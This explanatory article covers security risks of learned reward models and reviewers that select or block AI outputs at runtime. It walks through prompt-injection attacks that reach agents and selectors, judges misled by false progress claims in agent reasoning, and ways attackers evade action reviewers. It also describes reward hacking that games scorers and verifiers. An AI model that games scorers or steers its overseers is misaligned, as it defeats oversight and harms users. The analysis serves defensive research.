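# Security risks of using learned reward models to select or filter AI outputs at runtime

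## What does a reward model do when it selects outputs at runtime?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score that should predict how much people would like the answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly use reward models in training. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

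Some developers also keep a reward model running in the finished product. The language model writes one or more possible outputs, called candidates, for a prompt, and the reward model's scores determine which one, if any, the user receives. A learned scorer used this way is a selector. The term also covers scorers trained on other data, such as records of which past outputs worked, and language models used as judges.

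A selector can improve a product without retraining the language model, but it requires more computing. It also gives attackers a second target, because anyone who can influence the scores can influence what reaches the user, even if the language model itself works as intended. How far that influence goes depends partly on what the reward model learned to score during training.

### Training on pairs of answers

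The usual training data are comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. To build a network that can learn from these marks, developers take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an introductory book on the method. They then need a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

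P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance.

Training adjusts the network to make its average penalty over pairs of answers small. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where the winner is the answer that the person preferred. It is close to zero when the winner scores much higher than the loser, and it grows as the loser's score rises above the winner's.

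Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot how to dispute a card charge, and the system generates four candidates. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Content | Score | Score minus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct but curt | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| B | Correct, with each step explained | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| C | Advice about a lost card instead | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| D | Polished, with a made-up deadline | 3.1 | 1.1 |

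The formula gives an 87% probability that a person would prefer D to A, and a 62% probability that they would prefer D to B. The reward model predicts which answer a person comparing them would pick, and that person may not have checked the bank's deadlines. The model has no separate information about those deadlines.

### Why a cut-off has no trained meaning

In the last column of the table, every candidate's score is two points lower. The gap between D and A is still 1.9, so the predicted probability is still 87%, and every other prediction about this prompt is also unchanged. For any constant c, (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b). The penalty is therefore the same for both columns, and training does not favor either one. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training on preferences, proves the same result for rankings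 of any number of answers. The added term multiplies the numerator and denominator of every fraction by the same factor, which cancels.

Picking the best answer to one prompt is unaffected, because D scores highest in both columns. But with a fixed cut-off of 2, B and D pass in the first column and nothing passes in the second, even though both sets of scores fit the training data equally well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability of anything, and that a system using it as a safety gate needs an extra calibration step.

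A reward model's scores can shift between sets of prompts, so a fixed cut-off can keep very different shares of the answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied reward models that filter training data, where a cut-off works just as it would at runtime. They set each model's cut-off to keep 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, a collection of human-rated answers. For five of six models, the same cut-off kept 26% to 35% of the other half but 46% to 60% of a related collection, HelpSteer2. Some of that shift may reflect real differences between the collections, which have different answers and raters. But average human ratings in HelpSteer2 barely differed between prompts, while differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores.

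The level of a score carries some information, so a single cut-off across prompts can sort answers better than chance. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of HelpSteer answers by raw score, those answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random choice. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the selection worse for all six models. But pairwise training gives no reason to choose one cut-off over another, and no assurance that a cut-off will still work when the prompts change.

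### How a guard model differs

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or outputs as allowed or forbidden. It learns from individually labeled examples rather than from comparisons between two answers. If s is its score for "forbidden", the penalty on a forbidden example is −log σ(s). Adding 2 to every score would lower the penalty on forbidden examples and raise it on allowed ones, so training determines the absolute level of the scores. A cut-off at σ(s) = 0.5 marks the point where text is as likely to be forbidden as allowed, at least if the text resembles the training data.

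A reward model, by contrast, can rank four dangerous answers without indicating that all four are dangerous. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) make the same point about quality, noting that a system that always delivers the top-scoring answer may deliver the least bad of a poor set. They propose letting the people who compare answers reject all of them. The score is then the log-odds that a person would choose the answer over rejecting everything, so zero is a natural cut-off.

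Other researchers have tried to get both properties from one network. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a "cost model" that scores harm. It learns from pairwise comparisons, and also from comparing each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, so that the sign of the score separates safe answers from unsafe ones. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the comparisons outweigh the safety labels. Ten answers to a prompt supply ten labels but 45 pairs, and even when both answers in a pair are harmless, the slightly less safe one must get the worse score. In one example, the older model gave a safe answer a cost of 0.80, which counted as unsafe, while a plain classifier gave it 0.05. One example does not show how common the fault is, but the fault follows directly from having so many more pairs than labels.

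The two kinds of model thus differ in how developers train them, and a product's name doesn't reliably show which kind it uses. Anyone assessing a selector needs to know whether its developers trained it on comparisons or on labels.

### Four ways to use the scores

The simplest runtime use is best-of-N, in which the system generates N candidates and delivers the one with the highest score. With the four candidates above, N is 4 and the customer receives D, including the deadline that does not exist. A bad output that the selector lets through is a false pass. Best-of-N does not prevent false passes, because it always delivers a candidate, even when all of them are bad, and picking the highest score tends to favour candidates that the scorer has overrated.

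A threshold filter delivers an output only if its score clears a fixed cut-off. In the version that refuses, the system generates one candidate and, if the score is too low, shows an apology or calls a human colleague. Suppose the cut-off is 2 and the first candidate, A, scores 1.2. The filter rejects A, and the customer gets no answer even though A was correct. Rejecting a good output is called a false block. If D had come first, the filter would have delivered it.

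The third use keeps the cut-off but generates another answer after each rejection. The system generates A, rejects it, then generates B and stops because B's score of 2.6 meets the cut-off. The customer gets the best of the four answers, but only because of their order. The system never generates C and D, which saves half the computing of best-of-4. With the scores in the last column of the table, it would reject all four candidates and keep generating until it reached the limit set by its developers. Rho and Lee combine this rule with best-of-N. Their system generates a small batch, takes the top candidate, and generates another batch only if that candidate misses the cut-off. In their experiments, this let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-N.

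The fourth use, step-by-step search, applies the scores before an answer is complete. The system proposes several next steps in a chain of reasoning or a software task, keeps the one that scores highest and continues from there. The scorer is often a process reward model, which Lambert distinguishes from an outcome reward model. Developers train process reward models on labels for individual steps (commonly −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct), and outcome reward models on whether the final answer was right. A scoring mistake early in a search affects the rest of it, because every later step builds on the one the system kept.

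### Which companies have disclosed a selector?

According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-N with a learned reward model is widely used in practice. Companies have described few such systems in any detail.

The fullest account comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a small reward model to score four candidate replies from a chatbot with 6 billion parameters, and sent the user the highest-scoring one. They trained the reward model on whether users continued the conversation and whether they pressed the button for a different reply, rather than on pairs of replies, so the score estimates the chance that a reply is engaging.

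The team measured the effect in A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product. The retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 new users each. After 30 days, retention was 30.3% higher, in relative terms, with a reward model that predicted both signals than with no reward model. Moving from four candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but the extra candidates required more computing, and in a separate test one added second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. The company kept using four candidates. The gains in engagement are little evidence of whether the replies were accurate or safe.

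Chai also said in a blog post that its app produced more than 70 million replies a day and that users asked to regenerate about 20% of them. The selector was trained on those clicks, so users could affect what it learned. Chai more recently reported 1 million daily users on its home page but did not explain there how the app now chooses its replies.

A more recent deployment is the critic in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained it on about 150,000 stretches of work from real use. Only 4% of these had a label showing how much of the agent's code survived into the final version, so they also trained the critic to predict 24 signs of good or bad work, such as insufficient testing. On software tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, choosing the attempt the critic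 scored highest out of eight solved 73.8% of tasks, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 did about as well and needed 1.35 attempts on average.

The same experiments show how a selector can do harm without an attacker. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks picked successful attempts 45.6% of the time, well below random choice. Even the better critic made many mistakes on real work. Measured by whether the code survived, 40% of the work it classed as successful was not, and it missed 13% of the real successes.

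OpenHands (2026) has built the critic into its command-line product, with a cut-off that users can change. The OpenHands documentation describes the feature as highly experimental, but it is on by default for customers who use the company's own model service. In one mode, the agent revises its work when the score is low, and a sample configuration sets the cut-off at 0.7 with at most three rounds. This is the third use listed above, except that the agent revises its work instead of starting over. Step-by-step search is less developed. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes an experimental feature that scores several possible next actions and takes the best.

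Anthropic has published benchmark results that used a scoring model to select outputs. *Claude's extended thinking*, from February 2025, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and computing equal to 256 independent samples. Anthropic said this kind of parallel sampling was not available in the newly released model. Three months later, its *Claude 4* announcement gave two sets of scores on a software benchmark. For the higher set, Anthropic generated several attempts, discarded those that broke existing tests, and used an "internal scoring model" to choose among the rest. Claude Opus 4 scored 79.4% with this method and 72.5% without it. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic trained the scoring model or whether any customer's output passes through it.

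Other coding products have disclosed a selector or something close to one, with even less detail. Since version 2.2, Cursor has compared the solutions of several agents working in parallel and recommended a winner, but its announcement does not explain how the judge works. Google's *Improved Jules Critic* (2025) describes a critic that looks for bugs in the code its agent writes and shows users its evaluation as it runs, but does not indicate that the critic picks among candidates. In the disclosures reviewed here, one social chatbot and a handful of coding tools use a learned selector. It is not publicly known whether the largest general-purpose chatbots do.

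### Access and attack success rate

The gaps in disclosure matter for security because what an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute exactly how a change in the text changes the score. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's responses to queries. Chai and OpenHands both released models publicly, so an attacker can download copies and study them in private indefinitely. Anthropic has kept its scoring model internal, so an outsider could at most see which answers come out, and might not know that a selector was used.

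Researchers usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Anthropic tested its safeguards for computer use, which included a classifier, against prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in content that the model reads. The attack success rate was 26% without the safeguards and 12% with them. A rate per attempt can make a defence look stronger than it is. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at 12% each, the chance of at least one success would be about 72%.

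## What does a selector give an attacker to work on?

During training, language models often learn to produce outputs that a scorer rates highly even though they aren't good. Researchers call this reward hacking. At runtime, outsiders can exploit the same weaknesses in the scorer for their own goals.

### How runtime differs from training

During training, only the language model being trained exploits the reward model's errors. It does so without intent, because training reinforces outputs that score well by mistake along with good ones. Developers can inspect the outputs, stop the run and fix the reward model before releasing the language model to users.

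*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes reward hacking that occurred when the benchmark's automatic verifier was used as a source of reward. On some search tasks, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, and the language model acting as judge inside the verifier then passed work that should have failed. The paper reports that adding a check on the style of the output prevented further reward hacking.

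At runtime, outsiders deliberately try to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. The scorer stays the same between updates, so an exploit that someone finds today will probably still work tomorrow, and will work for anyone they tell. Attackers can often see whether an attempt succeeded and adjust the next one, while the developers may see only ordinary-looking traffic. An attacker who wants one forbidden answer or one fraudulent payment also needs to succeed only once, whereas a training algorithm usually has to reward an exploit many times before the language model uses it reliably.

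Outsiders also have disadvantages compared with a training run, which gets an exact score for every output it tries. A customer usually sees only the winning answer, and the provider can limit requests or close the account. How effectively an outsider can optimize against the selector therefore depends largely on how much feedback they get.

An attacker who sees every score can quickly exploit a fixed scorer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tested such an attacker, a search program that tried 16 variations on a candidate at each of 250 steps and kept the one that scored highest. Against a learned verifier that never changed, the score levelled off after about 15 steps, and the candidates' true quality stayed at 0.178. Correcting the verifier each round using real outcomes raised quality to 0.297, and it was still rising at the end. The same search reached 0.869 against a verifier that judged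 correctly. Most of the gap between the fixed verifier and the correct one remained after the updates because the learned verifier was too simple to judge well.

Much coarser feedback can be enough if the attacker knows the defence. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested a filter meant to catch false notes planted in an agent's memory. The attacker was a language model that knew which signals the filter looked for. After each failure, it learned only whether the filter had caught the note or the note had failed to convince the agent. On every model tested, the attacker succeeded as often as it did with no filter. This filter looked for particular wording and was probably easier to evade than a learned scorer, so the result does not show that every selector would fail as completely.

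### Who might attack, and what they can reach

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Four kinds of attacker matter for a selector.

| Attacker | Controls | Sees | Wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The prompt, any uploaded files and the number of attempts | The delivered answer or a refusal, but usually no scores or losing candidates | A jailbreak, meaning an output that the safeguards should have stopped |
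| A third party whose content the system reads | A web page, review, email or file, but not the user's request or the system's code | Often nothing, unless the system's action reaches them, as a message or purchase would | An answer or action that serves them, or a system that stops working |
| A rival who wants a copy | Many queries, often through ordinary accounts | Outputs, and scores if the product shows them | A surrogate, to save development costs or to rehearse attacks |
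| Someone who supplies feedback | Ratings, clicks and requests for a new answer | Changes in the product after its next update | A selector that favours their content or penalises someone else's |

One person can appear in several rows, as Chai's users do when they both write prompts and supply feedback. A rival may start as a paying customer. Extraction also helps the other attackers, because someone with a surrogate can test thousands of attempts offline and send only the promising ones to the real system.

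The user has the most direct way to attack a selector. The prompt goes to both the language model and the reward model, so a user can try to make the language model write a bad candidate and the reward model score it highly with the same prompt.

A third-party attacker can reach the system only through content it encounters while working for someone else. According to *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a proposal for securing web agents, the attacker can write reviews, comments, advertisements and the hidden labels that describe buttons to software, and can host a whole page. The attacker cannot alter the user's instruction, the agent's code or the browser's own interface. The proposal also classes the language model's reasoning as indirectly exposed to the attacker, since the model reasons about the page it has just read. The model's output may then carry the attacker's influence to the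 next component, which could be a selector.

Third parties usually get less feedback than users. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which describes training a model to write prompt injections, notes that an attacker would need a strong position to know whether the user's original task was completed. An attacker can realistically know this in their own test environment, but often not during a live attack. A third party may therefore have to prepare offline and hope the attack transfers to the live system.

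Attackers sometimes want to stop an agent from completing its task rather than take control of it. For example, a seller who wants to keep customers from comparing prices might be satisfied if the agent fails. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), a study of attacks on search agents, counts a refusal to answer as a separate kind of success for the attacker. An agent can refuse when planted text contradicts genuine documents and it cannot resolve the conflict. In tests of *ActGuard* (2026), a defence that checks an agent's actions before they run, heavy repetition of the planted text caused so many checks and retries that some tasks ran out of attempts.

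### Tracing influence through an agent

Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured what a third party gains when a web agent uses a selector, in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a shopping site and a forum. In each task, a user gives the agent an ordinary goal, and another user of the site, such as a seller, tries to redirect the agent. Some attackers want the agent to get a product's colour or price wrong, while others want it to put an item in the cart or post a comment.

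The attacker could change only one piece of text or one image in their own listing. The image changes were too slight for a person to notice, and the image filled less than 5% of the page the agent saw. In the experiments on selectors, the agent ran on GPT-4o with a captioner, a smaller model that describes images in words. The researchers had white-box access to the captioner, so they could compute image changes that made it produce the attacker's text. This worked for 92% of captions, and the agent then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks.

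To see where the attack lost or gained strength, the researchers drew the agent as a graph. Each component is a point, and an arrow shows where its output goes. Every arrow e gets a weight:

λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

c is the output passed along the arrow. AdvIn(c) is the highest attack success rate that this output could cause if the attacker did not interfere with anything further along, and E is the average over runs. In these experiments AdvIn(c) is always 0 or 1. It is 1 for a caption if a model that followed the caption perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 1 for an action if the action leads to that goal.

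In the paper's hypothetical example, 80% of captions carry the attacker's instruction, and the agent obeys half of those captions. The arrow from the captioner to the agent then has a weight of 0.8, and the arrow leaving the agent has a weight of 0.4. The drop measures how well the agent resists. In the real experiment, the weight fell from 0.92 to 0.31, so GPT-4o ignored about two thirds of the hostile captions. A weight depends only on what comes before its arrow, so researchers can measure it once and reuse it when they add another component downstream.

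Wu and colleagues then added two kinds of selector. The first was a tree search, a form of the step-by-step search described earlier. At each step the agent proposed up to three different actions, a value function scored how well each served the user's goal, and the search used those scores to choose one. The second was an evaluator that read the agent's whole attempt and either accepted it or wrote a criticism and had the agent try once more. The researchers gave each component either a clean caption or the attacker's version.

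| What the attacker reached | Attack success with tree search | Attack success with evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only | 26% | 25% |
| The agent and the selector | 38% | 36% |
| The selector only | 8% | 8% |

Without a selector, the figure was 31%. Both selectors therefore made the agent safer when they read clean captions and less safe when they read the attacker's. Five percentage points is ten tasks out of 200, so chance could explain much of the improvement over the plain agent. The differences of 12 and 11 points between clean and attacked selectors are harder to attribute to chance, and two quite different designs produced the same pattern.

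With clean captions, the evaluator accepted a hijacked first attempt in 18% of tasks, and second attempts added another 7%. With hostile captions, it accepted a hijacked first attempt in 21% of tasks. The total was 36%, so second attempts must have added about 15%. Most of the increase came from retries. The attacked evaluator was more likely to reject sound work, and in 6% of tasks its criticism steered the agent toward the attacker's goal. Wrongly rejecting sound work can therefore lead to a successful attack if the system retries after a rejection.

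The bottom row is perhaps the most surprising, because the agent itself read nothing hostile in that case. The tree search has the agent propose several different actions, including some it would rarely choose on its own. If one of them suits the attacker, the attacked value function may give it the highest score. The attacked evaluator had its effect through its criticism, which contained the attacker's goal in 9% of tasks.

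An attack on a system that compares candidates needs two things to happen. At least one candidate has to serve the attacker, and the selector has to pick it:

P(attack succeeds) = P(a bad candidate exists) × P(the selector picks it, given that it exists)

Generating more candidates tends to raise the first probability. A selector that compares the candidates with the user's real goal lowers the second. If the attacker can also influence what the selector reads, the second probability rises again and the extra computation helps the attacker. The lesson from Wu and colleagues is that a selector reliably helps only while the attacker cannot influence what it reads.

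A selector is hard to isolate fully from an attacker because it has to read the candidates, which a hijacked agent can write. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this kind of influence using 800 recorded runs of web agents and nine models as judges. The researchers rewrote the agents' written reasoning and left every action and screenshot unchanged. When the reasoning claimed progress that had not happened, the rate of false passes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase for GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. The study shows that an agent's own words can influence a judge, but no outside attacker took part, so it does not show how often an injection would make an agent write such false claims.

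Wu and colleagues got their results with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and later models resist injected instructions better. Their search was also shallow, even by the standards of the time, because it looked one step ahead and compared three actions. A deeper search might give an attacker more chances, or it might expose the bad action before the agent took it.

The compromise was also simulated. The researchers chose which components received a hostile caption, whereas in a real product the same web page might reach both the agent and the selector. The 31% starting point depends on the white-box captioner. When GPT-4o looked at the screenshots without a captioner, an image attack developed on other models succeeded only 10% of the time, although planted text succeeded 40% of the time. The tasks were ones that an earlier agent could already solve, and each began on the page with the planted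 content. The figures therefore describe what happens after an agent meets an attack, but do not measure how often it would meet one.

### What tests on newer agents add

Agents still choose among candidates. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a design in which a judge picks the best of several actions at each step, and proposes one in which it picks the best of several complete runs. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) lists several recent agents that generate, search and select in similar ways.

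The closest security tests on newer models use a simpler setup, where a second model approves or blocks one proposed action at a time. This reviewer counts as a selector because it decides whether the action goes through, but it does not rank candidates.

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested such a reviewer on a simulated airline's customer service agent, using GPT-5.4 for both the reviewer and the agent. They used 24 requests that company policy required the agent to refuse, and ran each four times. The reviewer read the whole conversation, including text that an attacker could have written. When they planted a false note of approval in the airline's data, forbidden actions went through in 2 of 96 runs with the reviewer and 11 without it.

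The attacks weakened the reviewer somewhat. With no attack, the agent correctly refused all 24 requests in all four runs. When users falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the share of requests it correctly refused in all four runs fell to 87.5%, still better than the 75% without a reviewer. However, these were three fixed tests, and an adaptive attacker would have looked for wording that worked on this particular reviewer.

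A larger test has the same gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation of coding agents from July 2026, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when it ran with full access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's reviewer checked its actions. That reviewer reads outside material, including the results of the agent's commands and tools, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation.

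With Anthropic's reviewer in place, three Claude models each withstood all 720 attempts. This is little evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, since the average success rate against the Claude models was only 0.09% without it. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not aimed them at either company's reviewer.

These results qualify the lesson from 2024. A reviewer that reads hostile text can still stop many attacks that were not designed to fool it. The results are less reassuring when people try to fool it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's reviewer blocked 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories, but their own human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands that the user had not authorised. The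 researchers warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

Some companies keep untrusted text away from the reviewer. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a Google model that receives only a summary of each proposed action and no unfiltered web content. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands or the agent's explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent still reads those results, and that an injection that takes over the agent has a chance of getting past the reviewer too.

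Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Anthropic's system and put its success rate at 80%. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that in a few cases the reviewer stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code. These false blocks helped the attacker, as in the 2024 attack on the evaluator.

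## Why does picking the highest score favour the scorer's errors?

Best-of-N tends to select answers that the scorer has overrated, even when nobody is attacking the system. The effect grows with the number of candidates and gets worse when someone chooses the prompt to exploit it.

### The winner's curse

The score of candidate i can be written as

S_i = R_i + ε_i

where R_i is the candidate's true quality and ε_i is the scorer's error. Suppose the errors average zero and do not depend on quality. A system that delivered a random candidate would then have an average error of zero. Best-of-N picks by score, and a larger error makes a candidate more likely to win, whatever the other candidates score. Candidates with positive errors therefore win more often than equally good candidates with negative ones, and the winner's average error is above zero.

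Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) explains that the highest bidder in an auction has typically overestimated what the item is worth, and that in best-of-N, the scorer has typically overestimated the output with the highest score.

The size of the error is easy to calculate if quality and error follow independent normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the expected quality of an answer with score s:

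E[R | S = s] = E[R] + (s − E[S]) × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ε))

If true quality and error both have variance 1, half of the winner's lead over the average score is real and half is error. The winner's average error is 0.73 with four candidates and 1.66 with 64. Its true quality is above average by the same amounts, so adding candidates still helps. In this simple case, the winner's curse inflates the winning score but does not make the choice worse. Quality can fall as N grows only if the errors follow some other pattern.

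### How far best-of-N moves the outputs

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the outputs away from what the language model would write on its own, usually using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made an output, averaged over the outputs that the system delivers.

To find this for best-of-N, give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the language model's outputs that score lower. A random candidate is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N has a rank below u only if all N candidates do, which happens with probability u^N, so the winner's rank has the density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

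log N − (N−1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for four candidates, 3.2 for 64 and 4.5 for 256. Many papers treated it as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is close to exact when the language model rarely writes the same output twice, but it can also be far too high. For example, if a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large N is.

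The bound is an average over all outputs, so it can grow slowly even while some outputs become much more likely. The density N·u^(N−1) can be as high as N, so best-of-N can make a single output up to N times as likely, and outputs at the very top of the ranking come close to that limit. If the language model writes the top-ranked output once in 1,000 tries, best-of-64 returns it about once in 16 queries.

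### A rare flaw at the top of the ranking

Suppose 1% of the candidates for some prompt have a flaw, such as the made-up deadline in the bank example, that makes the scorer rank them above all the others. Another 50% are bad in ordinary ways and rank at the bottom, and the remaining 49% are good and rank in between. These numbers are invented for illustration.

A flawed answer wins whenever at least one of the N candidates has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. A good answer wins if no candidate is flawed and at least one is good, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.5^N.

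| Candidates (N) | Flawed answer wins | Good answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49% |
| 4 | 4% | 90% |
| 6 | 6% | 93% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. If testers paired each good answer with a bad or flawed one, this scorer would rate the good answer higher 98% of the time. Yet when choosing from 256 candidates, it would almost always pick a flawed answer.

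*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same thing happens in general. When the scorer picks from N = 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking. A flaw confined to the top share δ of the ranking has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, so a flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 would barely show in tests with 64 candidates. The researchers warn against assuming that quality will keep rising with N because it has risen so far. Tests on pools of 100 candidates don't establish how a scorer will behave on pools of 1,000.

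### Filters that try again

A threshold filter has a related weakness if the system generates a new candidate after each rejection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack prompt makes 90% of candidates bad, and the filter passes 5% of bad candidates and 95% of good ones.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 900 are bad and 45 of those pass. The other 100 are good and 95 of those pass. If the system refuses to answer after one failure, it delivers a bad answer on 4.5% of queries and a good answer on 9.5%, and it refuses the other 86%.

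If the system keeps generating until something passes, it always delivers one of the candidates that pass. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this candidate is bad:

P(bad | pass) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but resampling makes a bad answer seven times as likely. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the damage. The system delivers a bad answer on about 12% of queries with at most three attempts, and on about 25% with at most ten.

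Tests on ordinary prompts would not reveal this. If only 1% of candidates are bad, the system delivers a bad answer on about 0.05% of queries, whether it refuses or resamples. The calculation also assumes that the filter's mistakes on different candidates are independent. If the filter makes the same mistake on every bad candidate for a prompt, the first one will get through.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in code generation. They generated programs until one passed a set of unit tests (short automatic checks), then ran a much larger set of tests to see whether it was correct. Even with unlimited computing, more attempts cannot raise accuracy above P(correct | pass), the probability that a program that passes the unit tests is correct. Weaker language models produced more incorrect programs that passed,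 and some could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt however many attempts they made.

More attempts can also make results worse when false passes do harm, because problems that take many attempts tend to be harder, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because the expected harm from a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a correct one. The study used unit tests rather than a learned scorer, but the limit applies to any filter with false passes.

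### Why quality rises and then falls

In the rare-flaw example, the chance of a good answer rises until N = 6 and then falls, while the average winning score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues call this inference-time reward hacking. They call the setting with the highest true quality, here N = 6, the hacking threshold.

The density of the winner's rank explains the shape. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The average quality of what best-of-N delivers is then

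V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

When N is small, the winner can come from much of the ranking, and increasing N mostly helps avoid the bad answers near the bottom. Once N is large, the winner almost always comes from near the top, and increasing N further moves it closer to u = 1. If quality rises with rank over most of the range but drops near the top, the quality of the selected answer first rises and then falls as N grows.

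Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns, in which quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Their claim that quality can never change direction more than once, for any bounded measure of true quality, is too broad. A scorer that is right up to the 99.9th percentile, wrong above it and right again for the top millionth would make quality rise, fall and rise again. Gui and colleagues later proved a safer result, that V(N) changes direction no more often than Q(u), so quality changes direction at most once if Q(u) does.

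The pattern depends largely on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues studied errors that are independent of quality, assuming a limit on how good an answer can be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, more candidates never hurt. With Laplace errors, which are large more often, quality levels off above average. With heavy-tailed errors, which are huge more often still, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and best-of-N does no better than a random pick. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that for some heavy-tailed errors, a higher score among the top scores goes with lower quality.

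Errors that depend on quality can do damage even without heavy tails. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

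N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If correct answers score one point higher on average, N*, the number of candidates that are safe to use, is about 259 when the standard deviation is 0.3 points larger for wrong answers, and about 23 when it is 0.4 points larger. A small change in the scorer can therefore change N* greatly. When Yano and colleagues scored real answers with six recent reward models, correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

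Researchers have repeatedly found that true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models to imitate a larger one and treated the larger one's scores as the truth. True quality under best-of-N followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the scorer. They chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

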